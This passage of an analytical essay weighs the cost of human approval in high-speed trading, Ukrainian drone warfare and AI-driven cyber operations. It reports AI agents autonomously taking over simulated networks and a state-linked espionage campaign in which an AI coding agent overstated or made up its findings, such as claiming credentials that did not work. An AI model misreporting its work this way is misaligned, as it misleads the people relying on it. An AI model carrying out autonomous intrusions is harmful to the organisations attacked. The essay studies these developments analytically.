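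Knight was trying to fill 212 small customer orders. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC's order against the firm, or about 19,000 trades for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. The losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

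Knight's staff had time to intervene during the 45 minutes, and they did, but they didn't know what was wrong. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The firm had no written procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading.

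Approving every order by hand would have prevented the loss, but it would also have ended Knight's business. Less drastic controls would have prevented most of the loss. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have stopped the router in about a second. A person with a working off switch could also have limited the damage. If the loss built up steadily, it grew by about $10 million a minute, so stopping the router after five minutes would have saved the firm about $400 million.

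The SEC fined Knight $12 million under its market access rule, which requires firms that trade directly on exchanges to have safeguards against such mistakes. Neither that rule nor the European Union rules that took effect in 2018 require a person to approve each order. The EU rules require trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and to have staff monitor the algorithms in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Regulators want automatic limits on trading and people supervising it, or "on the loop" in the terms used for missile defence.

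Requirements for newer AI agents are less settled. American banking regulators issued guidance on managing model risk in April 2026. Hsu, who used to head one of those regulators, and his colleagues point out that the guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI. They propose that firms document how much each agent may do by itself and which controls contain it. At the highest of their five levels of autonomy, an agent acts without approval, software blocks anything outside its limits, and a person hears about it afterwards. Their example is a system that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds.

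For lower levels, they suggest checking the approval logs. If people approve everything reflexively, the firm can't claim that they are supervising the agent. This is a sensible test, but so far it appears only in a working draft, and no regulator requires it.

### Trading halts

An exchange or its regulator can change how much traders gain from speed, whereas a navy can't change the speed of an enemy missile. The bluntest way to do this is to stop trading. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes near the end of the day. This happened four times in March 2020. A separate rule pauses trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds.

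Even a short trading halt can help steady prices. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. An automatic mechanism in Chicago paused trading in the main S&P 500 future for five seconds, which gave other buyers a chance to arrive. The price steadied and began to recover soon after trading resumed.

While a halt lasts, the fastest firm has no advantage over the slowest, but investors can't sell even if they urgently need to. Only large price movements trigger halts, so halts don't affect the £2 races.

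### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, which would remove most of the reward for those races. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all together at a single price.

If the news that raises the shares' value to £10.05 comes halfway through the interval, the firm offering 1,000 of them at £10.01 has 50 milliseconds to withdraw its offer, which is plenty of time for a computer. If it fails to withdraw, the three buyers have to compete on price. Each is willing to pay almost £10.05, so they bid the price up to about that level and the firm gets most of the £40.

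Speed still matters if news arrives so close to the end of the interval that a fast firm can act in time and a slower one can't. But if one firm is 10 microseconds faster than another, this happens only when the news arrives within a particular 10 microseconds of the 100,000-microsecond interval. The faster firm therefore benefits only once in 10,000 times, which would hardly justify building a new cable.

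Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce what investors pay to trade immediately by about 17%, with estimates from 7% to 42% depending on how a race is defined. Batching may also improve safety. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that it would remove the incentive to sacrifice robust code for speed and make small flash crashes less likely. Every safety check in a program takes time, so a firm that adds one in a continuous market may lose the race.

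Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would mainly remove the advantage of a very fast machine over a fairly fast one. They wouldn't bring back human approval, because a person needs about a fifth of a second just to react. With intervals of several seconds, a person could sometimes withdraw a stale quote by hand, but everyone would have to wait longer to trade.

Aquilina and colleagues note that the firms that profit from the present system have good reason to defend it. Exchanges can also move from batch to continuous trading. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders in batches every few seconds, did so in March 2020, giving its traders a new reason to compete on speed.

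## Attack drones in Ukraine

Autonomy is valuable for attack drones in Ukraine because enemy jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, and because skilled pilots are scarce. Skipping human approval would save little time, since a pilot usually has minutes to choose a target.

The most common attack drone is a small quadcopter that soldiers call a first-person-view drone, or FPV. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera and flies it into the target. One flight costs about $500, according to Jajcay (2025) in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. Ukraine built more than 1.5 million FPVs in 2024, according to Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025). Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, said the country will make over 7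 million in 2026 (Kakissis 2026, *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*).

### The last few hundred metres

In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose a drone is 10 km from its pilot and 200 metres from a jammer beside the target. The jammer is 50 times closer, so at equal power its signal reaches the drone 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's. This is why a small portable jammer can protect a vehicle or a trench. CSIS puts the radius of the protected zone at roughly 200 to 300 metres. A jammed drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 10 to 15 seconds to cover that distance, long enough for a gust of wind or a turn by the target to make it miss.

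Hills and buildings also block the signal when the drone descends. Pilots on Jajcay's team sometimes flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped it would stay on course after they lost control.

Terminal guidance lets a computer on the drone fly this last stretch. With The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, the pilot finds a truck in the camera picture and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another steers the drone towards it. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the computer takes over for the last 500 metres, so the pilot can lock on before the drone reaches the jammed zone. The module costs $50 to $100.

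Guidance also helps when nobody is jamming. CSIS reports that the radio link can delay the picture and the commands by two to three seconds. A truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time.

A drone with terminal guidance still has a human in the loop, because a person approves the target before the attack. An army can therefore get the higher hit rate without giving up human approval. However, the pilot can't call off the attack once the link is gone, for instance if a truck turns out to be carrying wounded people.

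### How much guidance improves the hit rate

According to the best-known figures, from a CSIS report, about 10–20% of strikes succeed without autonomous navigation and 70–80% succeed with it. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and officials and with companies that make the technology. Several interviewees agreed on the numbers, but the report includes no flight counts to support them. They do fit the report's other claim, that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. At a 12% hit rate, a hit takes about eight drones on average, and at 75% it takes 1.3.

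The gain depends on the pilot's skill. The same report gives highly skilled pilots a success rate of 30–50% without guidance. Raising that to 70–80% is a 1.4- to 2.7-fold improvement, whereas going from 10% to 80% would be eightfold.

Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025, kept his own statistics. In 43% of his team's flights, the drone hit the intended target and exploded. The rate was 20–30% when missions the team had to refuse, for example because of bad weather or technical faults, were included. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of flights.

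If guidance had saved every jammed flight, and those flights had hit as often as the ones that enemy jammers did not bring down (43 out of every 69), the team's rate would have been 62%. If all of them had hit, the rate would have been 74%, which is inside the CSIS range, but some would have failed for other reasons. The true figure could be higher than 62% because guidance would also correct some pilot errors, but guidance can't help with the roughly one flight in ten that hit without exploding. This is one team's experience, and Jajcay doesn't give the number of flights.

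The other public figures are weaker. Azhnyuk claimed in September 2025 that his module makes strikes two to four times as effective, according to UNITED24 Media reporter Litnarovych. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reports that the first ten test launches all hit. A drone with a true hit rate of 75% would hit ten out of ten in about one of every 18 such tests, so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish a rate near 100%. Kirichenko (2025) presents a rise from 30–50% to around 80% as an established fact.

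Reports from 2026 mostly show how far the technology has spread. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that it reached FPVs on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range "middle-strike" drones in spring 2026, and that it largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay had described. But there still seems to be no public count that compares guided with unguided flights.

Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports that Ukraine's official tally for 2025 was 819,737 successful drone strikes, all confirmed on video. If Ukraine's 2025 production was between the 1.5 million FPVs it built in 2024 and the 7 million Azhnyuk expects for 2026, it recorded one hit for every two to nine FPVs built. The comparison is crude, because the tally includes bomber drones that fly many times and the army may not have used every FPV it received. Still, it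 suggests that many FPVs either missed or never took off.

### Who chooses the target

Terminal guidance after a human has chosen the target is now routine. In 2024 the Ukrainian military began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5% of the country's production that year. By October 2026 dozens of units were using a drone from just one company, The Fourth Law, according to NPR. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, confirms that a human chooses the target and the company's TFL-1 module keeps guiding the drone if the link fails.

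Letting a drone select its own targets is a larger step. It would attack whatever matched its target list, without a pilot confirming the match. Recognition software already labels objects in the camera feed. One Ukrainian system, ZIR, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, among other things. In March 2025 CSIS found that people still decided whether to attack.

By autumn 2026 this was less clear. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert says that an operator can lead a drone to an area, after which it searches for and identifies the target itself, even if it loses contact. According to The AI Policy Podcast, a later report by Bondar claims that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous system in combat. Some drones probably select their own targets, but nobody outside the two militaries can say how many. Strike videos don't show whether a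 person or the drone chose the target.

Machine selection gives a real advantage when the link fails before the target comes into view, since a pilot can't approve a truck they can't see. Middle-strike drones hunt supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front, where links are hardest to maintain. Civilians use the same roads, and an ammunition van may look like a family's van. The expert who spoke to UNN warned that an error during an unsupervised 200 km flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops. Commanders can reduce the danger by limiting the search to a small area and a few vehicle types, much as an air-defence ship's crew sets its firing rules in advance.

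Swarms, or groups of drones that coordinate, would go further by dividing the targets among themselves. Suppose ten drones each pick one of ten trucks at random and never miss. On average they hit only 6.5 different trucks, because some drones pick the same one. If they coordinate, they hit all ten. In early 2025 CSIS found only small-scale experiments with swarms in Ukraine. White (2026), of the US Army War College, wrote in November that AI platforms there coordinate swarms and reassign roles when they predict jamming, but cites no source for this.

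### Pilots

The standard Ukrainian course for drone pilots takes about five weeks, and Jajcay writes that training a highly proficient pilot can take months. CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* repeats a claim that learning to use the TFL-1 takes ten seconds. That may be enough time to learn the switch, but the pilot still has to fly the drone to within sight of a target. Autonomy shortens training mainly because the computer takes over the hardest part of the flight, so a mediocre pilot becomes useful sooner.

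Guidance also increases the number of hits each pilot can make in an hour. Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to strike in the best conditions, which allows four flights an hour. Raising the hit rate from 43% to 62% would increase hits from 1.7 to 2.5 an hour, with a person still choosing every target.

Suppose software does all the flying, and the operator spends only 3 of the 15 minutes finding and confirming a target. One operator could then run five drones in rotation and make 20 attacks an hour instead of four, while still approving each one. Most of the saving in labour comes from automating the flying.

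Removing the approval as well would free those 3 minutes, but the people who prepare and launch the drones would soon limit the rate of attack. In Jajcay's experience, a quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented take-off, so 20 attacks an hour would take about 27 drones an hour. There would also have to be 20 targets an hour worth attacking.

An operation without soldiers at the front can still require many people elsewhere. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS notes that people steered the machines by remote control. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) argue that the crews behind "unmanned" aircraft deserve more attention because these aircraft still depend on many people.

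### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone keeps the pilot in control until impact, even under jamming, because video and commands travel through a thin cable trailing behind the drone instead of by radio. Crews also don't have to wait for a free radio frequency, which sometimes took Jajcay's team half an hour. Without a radio transmitter, the drone uses less power, so it can land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle.

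The cable can snag on obstacles, and the drone can't easily circle or double back without tangling it. Jajcay had not used these drones himself, but he heard that they were even harder to fly than radio-controlled ones. Several pilots he spoke to resisted using them. Cable was in short supply, and a drone with 10 km of it cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one.

At those prices, a fibre-optic drone costs about $1,000 and a radio drone with terminal guidance costs $550 to $600. If the radio drone hits 62% of the time, each hit costs at most about $970. The fibre-optic drone would cost more per hit even if it never missed. The difference hardly matters when the target is a tank. A shortage of cable or pilots matters more, and a fibre-optic drone needs a good pilot for the whole flight.

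Over short distances, jamming alone doesn't force an army to give up human control. But a 10 km control cable can't reach a convoy 200 km away, and satellite links have limits too. An aviation expert quoted in 24 Канал's *Бьют на 2000 километров* points out that the satellite internet service Starlink doesn't work on Russian territory. He thinks pilots are unlikely to control Ukraine's long-range drones directly in the final stage. Deep strikes are therefore the strongest case for autonomy in this war.

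### The "battlefield singularity"

Paul Scharre, cited earlier on automatic missile defence, discusses the idea of a "battlefield singularity" in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. This is the point at which combat would become too fast for people to follow, forcing armies to take humans out of the loop altogether. Scharre expects movement in this direction to take decades.

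Scharre imagines automation spreading from missile defence until thousands of cooperating drones face each other along a whole front and respond to each other's moves. People could change the drones' general instructions but could not intervene in time. Armies might feel forced to accept this even if they disliked it. He quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

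Scharre presents this as a danger. He compares it to the flash crashes of high-speed trading, but points out that nobody can halt a war the way an exchange halts trading. He also thinks keeping humans in control is probably valuable even if AI becomes better at the thinking.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, expect AI to make people more important in war. They break a decision into parts, which Georgia Tech lists as data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a shape under a net is a tank. Judgment determines what to do about it, given one's goals and values. AI makes prediction easier, so people use more of it and need more good data and clear judgment to go with it. Both are often lacking in war, and an enemy has good reason to attack them.

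In 2022 a Ukrainian volunteer team trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in footage from roadside cameras. When the Russians retreated from the north, that footage became much less useful, and the team had to start again with drone video. Both armies also put out decoys, such as inflatable tanks, which corrupt the data. Somebody has to notice each change, collect new examples and label them.

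Even if judgment becomes more valuable, people don't have to exercise it before every shot. A commander can decide in the morning that drones may attack any armoured vehicle inside a certain area, and then nobody needs to approve each attack. So Goldfarb and Lindsay could be right about campaigns and Scharre about engagements that last seconds. They disagree more directly about whether fast machines would decide wars, and Ukraine offers some evidence on that.

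### What has limited the front

If a pilot takes 10 seconds to approve a target in a 15-minute mission, removing the approval shortens the mission by about 1%, because preparation and flight take up the rest of the time. Ground combat in Ukraine is therefore still far from being too fast for humans to make the decisions.

Drones that defend a trench against other drones are the most likely exception, because an FPV drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 200 metres in ten seconds. The Fourth Law plans to build sentry drones that would take off by themselves and ram the attacking drone. The case for automatic fire would be the same as in missile defence, but on a smaller scale.

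Weather stops many attacks before anyone has to approve them. FPVs can't fly in strong wind, rain, snow or fog, and few have night vision, which limits their use in winter, when nights in Ukraine last about 14 hours. Even a perfectly guided drone also needs a target it can find, and troops on both sides hide. In ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, the military analyst Rob Lee says infantry live underground because drones can strike anyone who goes outside.

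Even when a drone hits its target, it may add little to what other weapons can do. Most of Jajcay's missions were against targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a reusable bomber drone, had already struck. A trained mortar crew could fire in under five minutes, with shells that cost less than $100 each. He estimates that only a single-digit percentage of missions did something no other weapon could have done.

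Higher drone production has increased the number of attacks, but so far it has made the front hard to move. Scharre notes that drones overhead detect any force that gathers for an assault, which gives the defenders time to prepare. Taking ground still requires people, and a drone cannot hold a trench (DroneXL, 2026).

Attacks on supplies could matter more. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in July 2025 Russian drones were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, and that soldiers had to bring up supplies on foot. Axe thinks that Ukraine's guided middle-strike drones, which have attacked Russian convoys since spring 2026, may prove decisive. An analyst in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, is more cautious. He agrees that Russian pressure has weakened partly because of better drone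 use, but gives much more of the credit to Ukraine's success in combining drones with infantry and artillery.

Any lead may also be short. CSIS says an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, although encrypted software takes longer. By October 2026, according to NPR, Russia was using AI-enabled drones against Ukraine as well.

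## Cyber attack and defence

A cyberattack takes place almost entirely in software, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for interceptors, launch crews or good weather. Defenders have more to wait for, because a fix to a program still has to reach every computer that runs it without breaking anything. Taking humans out of the loop therefore makes a much bigger difference to some cyber tasks than to others.

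### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, builds imitation company networks for models to attack. In one of them, called The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that the job would take a human expert 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's multi-step attack on a test network, succeeding in three of ten attempts (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, April 2026). It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). No person helped the models, but nobody was defending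 the network either, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms.

AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports.

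Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error put the models further inside the network than AISI intended. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team was there to respond to an intrusion. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

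Tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, also suggest that models are improving faster at breaking into networks than at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100% of the simulated network attacks but only 52% of the evasion tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

None of these tests compares an unattended model with a person using the same model, which is the comparison that matters for an autonomy defector. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, though it noted that human guidance might improve the results. According to the blog post *Security Jujitsu*, the researchers who built AISI's earlier networks called human-AI teaming "the most operationally relevant threat model".

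### GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a real example of such teaming. A group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used the company's coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself.

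People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of which data to take. AI News reports that people made four to six decisions per campaign. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

There are several reasons to be careful with the 80–90% figure. It is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company could see only what the group did with Claude, so it may have missed human work elsewhere. Outside security researchers criticised the report for including no technical indicators that other organisations could look for in their own networks. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence and recommends in the same report that security teams use more of it. Finally, the figure doesn't account for the importance of each task, and choosing whom to attack may take a minute but matter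 more than hours of scanning.

The humans caused delay, but they were also needed to check the AI's work, because it often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. AISI's December results suggest that newer models can reliably complete a long attack without such checks, at least when nobody is actively defending against it.

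### What a few approvals cost an attacker

Anthropic gives example timings for two stages of the campaign. In one, the AI worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, the AI worked for 2 to 6 hours and the person for 5 to 20 minutes. If the shortest reviews went with the shortest tasks and the longest with the longest, removing the person would make the work only 3–6% faster. Even if the longest review went with the shortest task, the gain would be 17%.

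These figures count the time a person spends reviewing requests, but not the time requests wait before the person sees them. A campaign with 20 hours of machine work might need five approvals of 10 minutes each. If somebody is always on duty, the approvals add 50 minutes, or about 4%. If a single operator works eight hours a day, a request that arrives at a random time waits 5 hours and 20 minutes on average, and the campaign takes about 47.5 hours. Dropping the approvals would then make the campaign 2.4 times as fast, but hiring two more operators to cover three shifts would make it almost as fast.

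A ten-minute delay can decide whether an attack succeeds if the defender is about to stop it. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. If an intruder needs 30 minutes to get from the first computer to the valuable data, and waiting for human approval adds 10, the wait changes the outcome only when the defender takes between 30 and 40 minutes to respond. A faster defender stops the attack even without the delay, and a slower one is too late in either case.

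An attacker who keeps a few human approvals loses little today, because the AI's own work takes most of the time and most defenders are slower still. The approvals would matter more if defenders became fast enough for minutes to count, or if the AI did its work in minutes instead of hours. If the AI's 20 hours shrank to one, the same 50 minutes of approvals would nearly double the length of the campaign.

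### Many targets at once

Skilled cyberattackers have also been scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everybody else mostly faced crude automated scans. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that agents remove this labour shortage because they are cheap enough to examine any organisation closely, so being small or obscure no longer offers much protection.

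By November 2026 American agencies were describing automated cyberattacks as already under way. The FBI warned about ARTEX, a freely available agent tool for security testing that several groups had used for crime and espionage. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that in some cases ARTEX users went from first choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. One espionage group used it against more than 200 organisations and, despite a failure rate of around 95%, compromised at least nine.

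CISA, the American agency for civilian cyber defence, says that such tools change neither the techniques attackers use nor the flaws they look for. The tools make attackers faster and let them attempt more. Most of this advantage comes from having AI, and a group can gain it while still requiring human approval for some decisions. Suppose the espionage group's operators approved each of 200 targets, and then made four more decisions for each of the nine intrusions that worked. At 10 minutes each, these 236 decisions would take about 39 hours, or one person's working week. Most of those hours would go to targets that the group never breached, but each failure would take only 10 minutes of human time because it would not require the four later decisions.

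A large cyber operation needs many human reviewers if every agent requires regular approval. In July 2026, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. If 700 agents each stopped for a 10-minute review after every four hours of work, one reviewer could handle 25 agents, so the operation would need 28 reviewers on duty around the clock.

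An intelligence service could find those people but a small gang couldn't, so full autonomy is worth more to small groups than to states. South Korean police, for instance, arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. Most of the attacks were carried out with ARTEX.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

Defenders can use the same models to search their own software for vulnerabilities before attackers find them. But finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone writes a patch, tests it, and installs it wherever the software runs.

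AI can already do the first two steps without people. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the finals of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and the competing systems had to find and patch them with no human help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that together they found 54, or 86%. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task, and DARPA put the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes.

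Press reports from the time say that the systems patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws (68%), or 80% of the 54 they found. Ghanem gives 68% as the share of found flaws that were patched, which would be about 37 flaws. By either count, the systems found more flaws than they could fix, although DARPA scored the patches itself and no customers had to agree to install them.

Outside a contest, the gap between finding flaws and fixing them can be far wider. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. Maintainers are the people responsible for a program, and many in open-source software are volunteers. The count shows how quickly AI can produce more reports than people can deal with, but not what share of the flaws maintainers will eventually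 fix, because Anthropic was still working through its reports to them at the time.

How much time a defender saves by removing its own human review depends on how long the later steps take. Suppose AI needs an hour to find a flaw and an hour to write the patch, a person needs four hours to review it, testing takes a day, and customers take ten days to install it. The process takes 270 hours, and dropping the review saves 1.5% of that time. A company that runs its own online service doesn't have to wait for customers to install the patch. If it can test in an hour and install in two, the process takes nine hours with the review and five without, so dropping the review makes it 1.8 times as fast.

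Those ten days of waiting have become more dangerous, because a published patch reveals where the flaw was. Attackers can compare the old version of a program with the new one, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Google's threat researchers say attackers now use AI agents to automate this without human intervention, according to The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026).

The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first known attack that uses it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, according to an industry tracker cited in an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication. At the 2026 average, a customer who takes ten days to fix a flaw would be exposed for about nine of them. The NCSC now tells organisations to fix flaws within hours.

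### Checking the fix

The Cipher Brief article's main concern is human review, which it argues is the step that ensures defenders lose in some situations. That is plausible for a company with a nine-hour process. For a supplier whose customers take ten days to install a patch, the review adds only a minor delay and may prevent a bad patch from reaching all of them.

A second AI could do the checking instead, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Ghanem uses a formula from older research on software reliability. Let b be the probability that the AI writing the patch gets a particular case wrong, and t the probability that the checker misses the mistake. Across all cases, the share of mistakes that get past both is

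E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E means the average, and the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two tend to fail on the same cases. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are unrelated, the covariance is zero and 1% of patches go out with a mistake. If both always fail on the same difficult tenth of cases, the covariance is 9 percentage points and 10% go out with a mistake. The checker then adds nothing.

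Models trained on much of the same code may well share blind spots, though Ghanem says nobody has yet measured this across writing, defending and testing together. People share blind spots too. Conventional testing software and mathematical proofs can catch some kinds of mistake independently of any model, so a defender can reasonably drop the human check for those. Ghanem would keep people to decide what the program should do, take responsibility and stop the system if its internal checks fail.

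### Why defenders hesitate

A defender whose patch fails may take down its own service, and perhaps its customers' services too, whereas an attacker who fails against one company can try the next. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

The same problem arises during an intrusion. Software can raise an alarm within seconds, but Roth points out that deciding to take an important system offline can still take an hour. If intruders steal data within minutes of breaking in, a company that requires human approval for every defensive action will not stop them in time, however good its AI is. This delay is the strongest argument for removing the human in cyber defence.

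The rule for automatic fire in missile defence also applies here. Disconnecting a system is the better choice once the chance of a real attack exceeds F/(F + L), where F is now the loss from disconnecting a healthy system and L the loss from ignoring a real attack. Disconnecting an office laptop might cost $200 in lost work if the alarm is false, and ignoring the alarm might lead to a $100,000 breach if it is real. Software should therefore disconnect the laptop when the chance of an attack exceeds 0.2%. For a payment system, a false alarm might cost $1 million and a breach $2 million, which raises the threshold to 33%.

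It makes sense to let software isolate laptops by itself but have a person decide whether to isolate the payment system. Defenders can speed up that decision without automating it. CISA advises organisations to decide in advance who has the authority to contain an attack, and to practise doing it. This helps avoid delays that add no safety, such as an hour spent looking for the right manager.

Automatic responses are also risky because attackers can learn what triggers them. An attacker who can't get into a payment system might still set off enough alarms to make the defender's software shut the system down. Ghanem lists exposure to this sort of manipulation among five things to consider before letting a system act alone. The others are the consequences of a mistake, whether anyone can reverse it, how little time there is, and how easily somebody can verify the result.

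Current models may not be good enough for most of this. Simbian, a company that sells AI for security operations, tested leading models on records from real systems and found that they fell well short of acting as stand-alone defenders, according to SecurityBrief US. Simbian has a commercial interest in this result, and a general-purpose model might do better with more specialised tools. Still, the better-documented defensive successes involve people. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

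Defenders also run short of staff when attacks come in waves. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) warns that organisations may struggle to get immediate help from specialist response firms at those times. Automation would relieve some of that shortage even if a person still approved the drastic steps, because much of the work is collecting and sorting records. Elastic found that two-thirds of security teams lose a full day every week combining data from separate tools.

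### How long the advantage lasts

Once defenders fix a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against updated systems. If software never changed, these fixes would gradually exhaust the supply of flaws. But programmers keep adding code, and a stronger model may find flaws that an earlier one missed, so nobody knows whether the supply is shrinking.

There is some evidence that strong defences still hold. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI nevertheless placed Astra at the "Critical" level of its own safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The term "hardened" evidently covers a range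 of defence levels.

Most organisations fall far short of that standard. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual report began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. Finding obscure flaws in well-maintained software won't help a company that has left an old system open to the internet. Some older industrial equipment is difficult to patch, and some cannot support modern security at all. If nobody can patch or monitor a piece of equipment, the NCSC advises taking it offline. This works immediately, but the organisation has to do without the connection.

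No single attacker is likely to keep a lead for long either, because others can easily remove approvals too and get hold of similar models. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months. The NCSC now puts the lag at 4 to 6 months and expects open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

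That lag gives defenders with early access to the leading models time to find and fix flaws before most attackers have models as good. A cloud company that installs patches in hours can use nearly all of that time. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year may get no benefit before the open models arrive, even if AI writes every patch on the first day.

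## Software development

Security patches are a small part of the code programmers write. Most code adds or changes features, and there too AI has sped up writing the code far more than the steps that follow.

Suppose a company that sells accounting software wants to let its customers export invoices to a spreadsheet. Someone first decides what the export should contain, which is the specification. A developer writes the code, or has an AI write it, and saves it in small batches called commits. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add those commits to the main copy of the program. A colleague reviews the proposal and merges it, which makes the code part of the program. Later, the company bundles it with other changes into a release, and customers may or may not use the new export.

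Most companies keep a human in the loop to review the AI's code. An autonomy defector would add the code to the program and release it to customers without this review.

### How much each stage has gained

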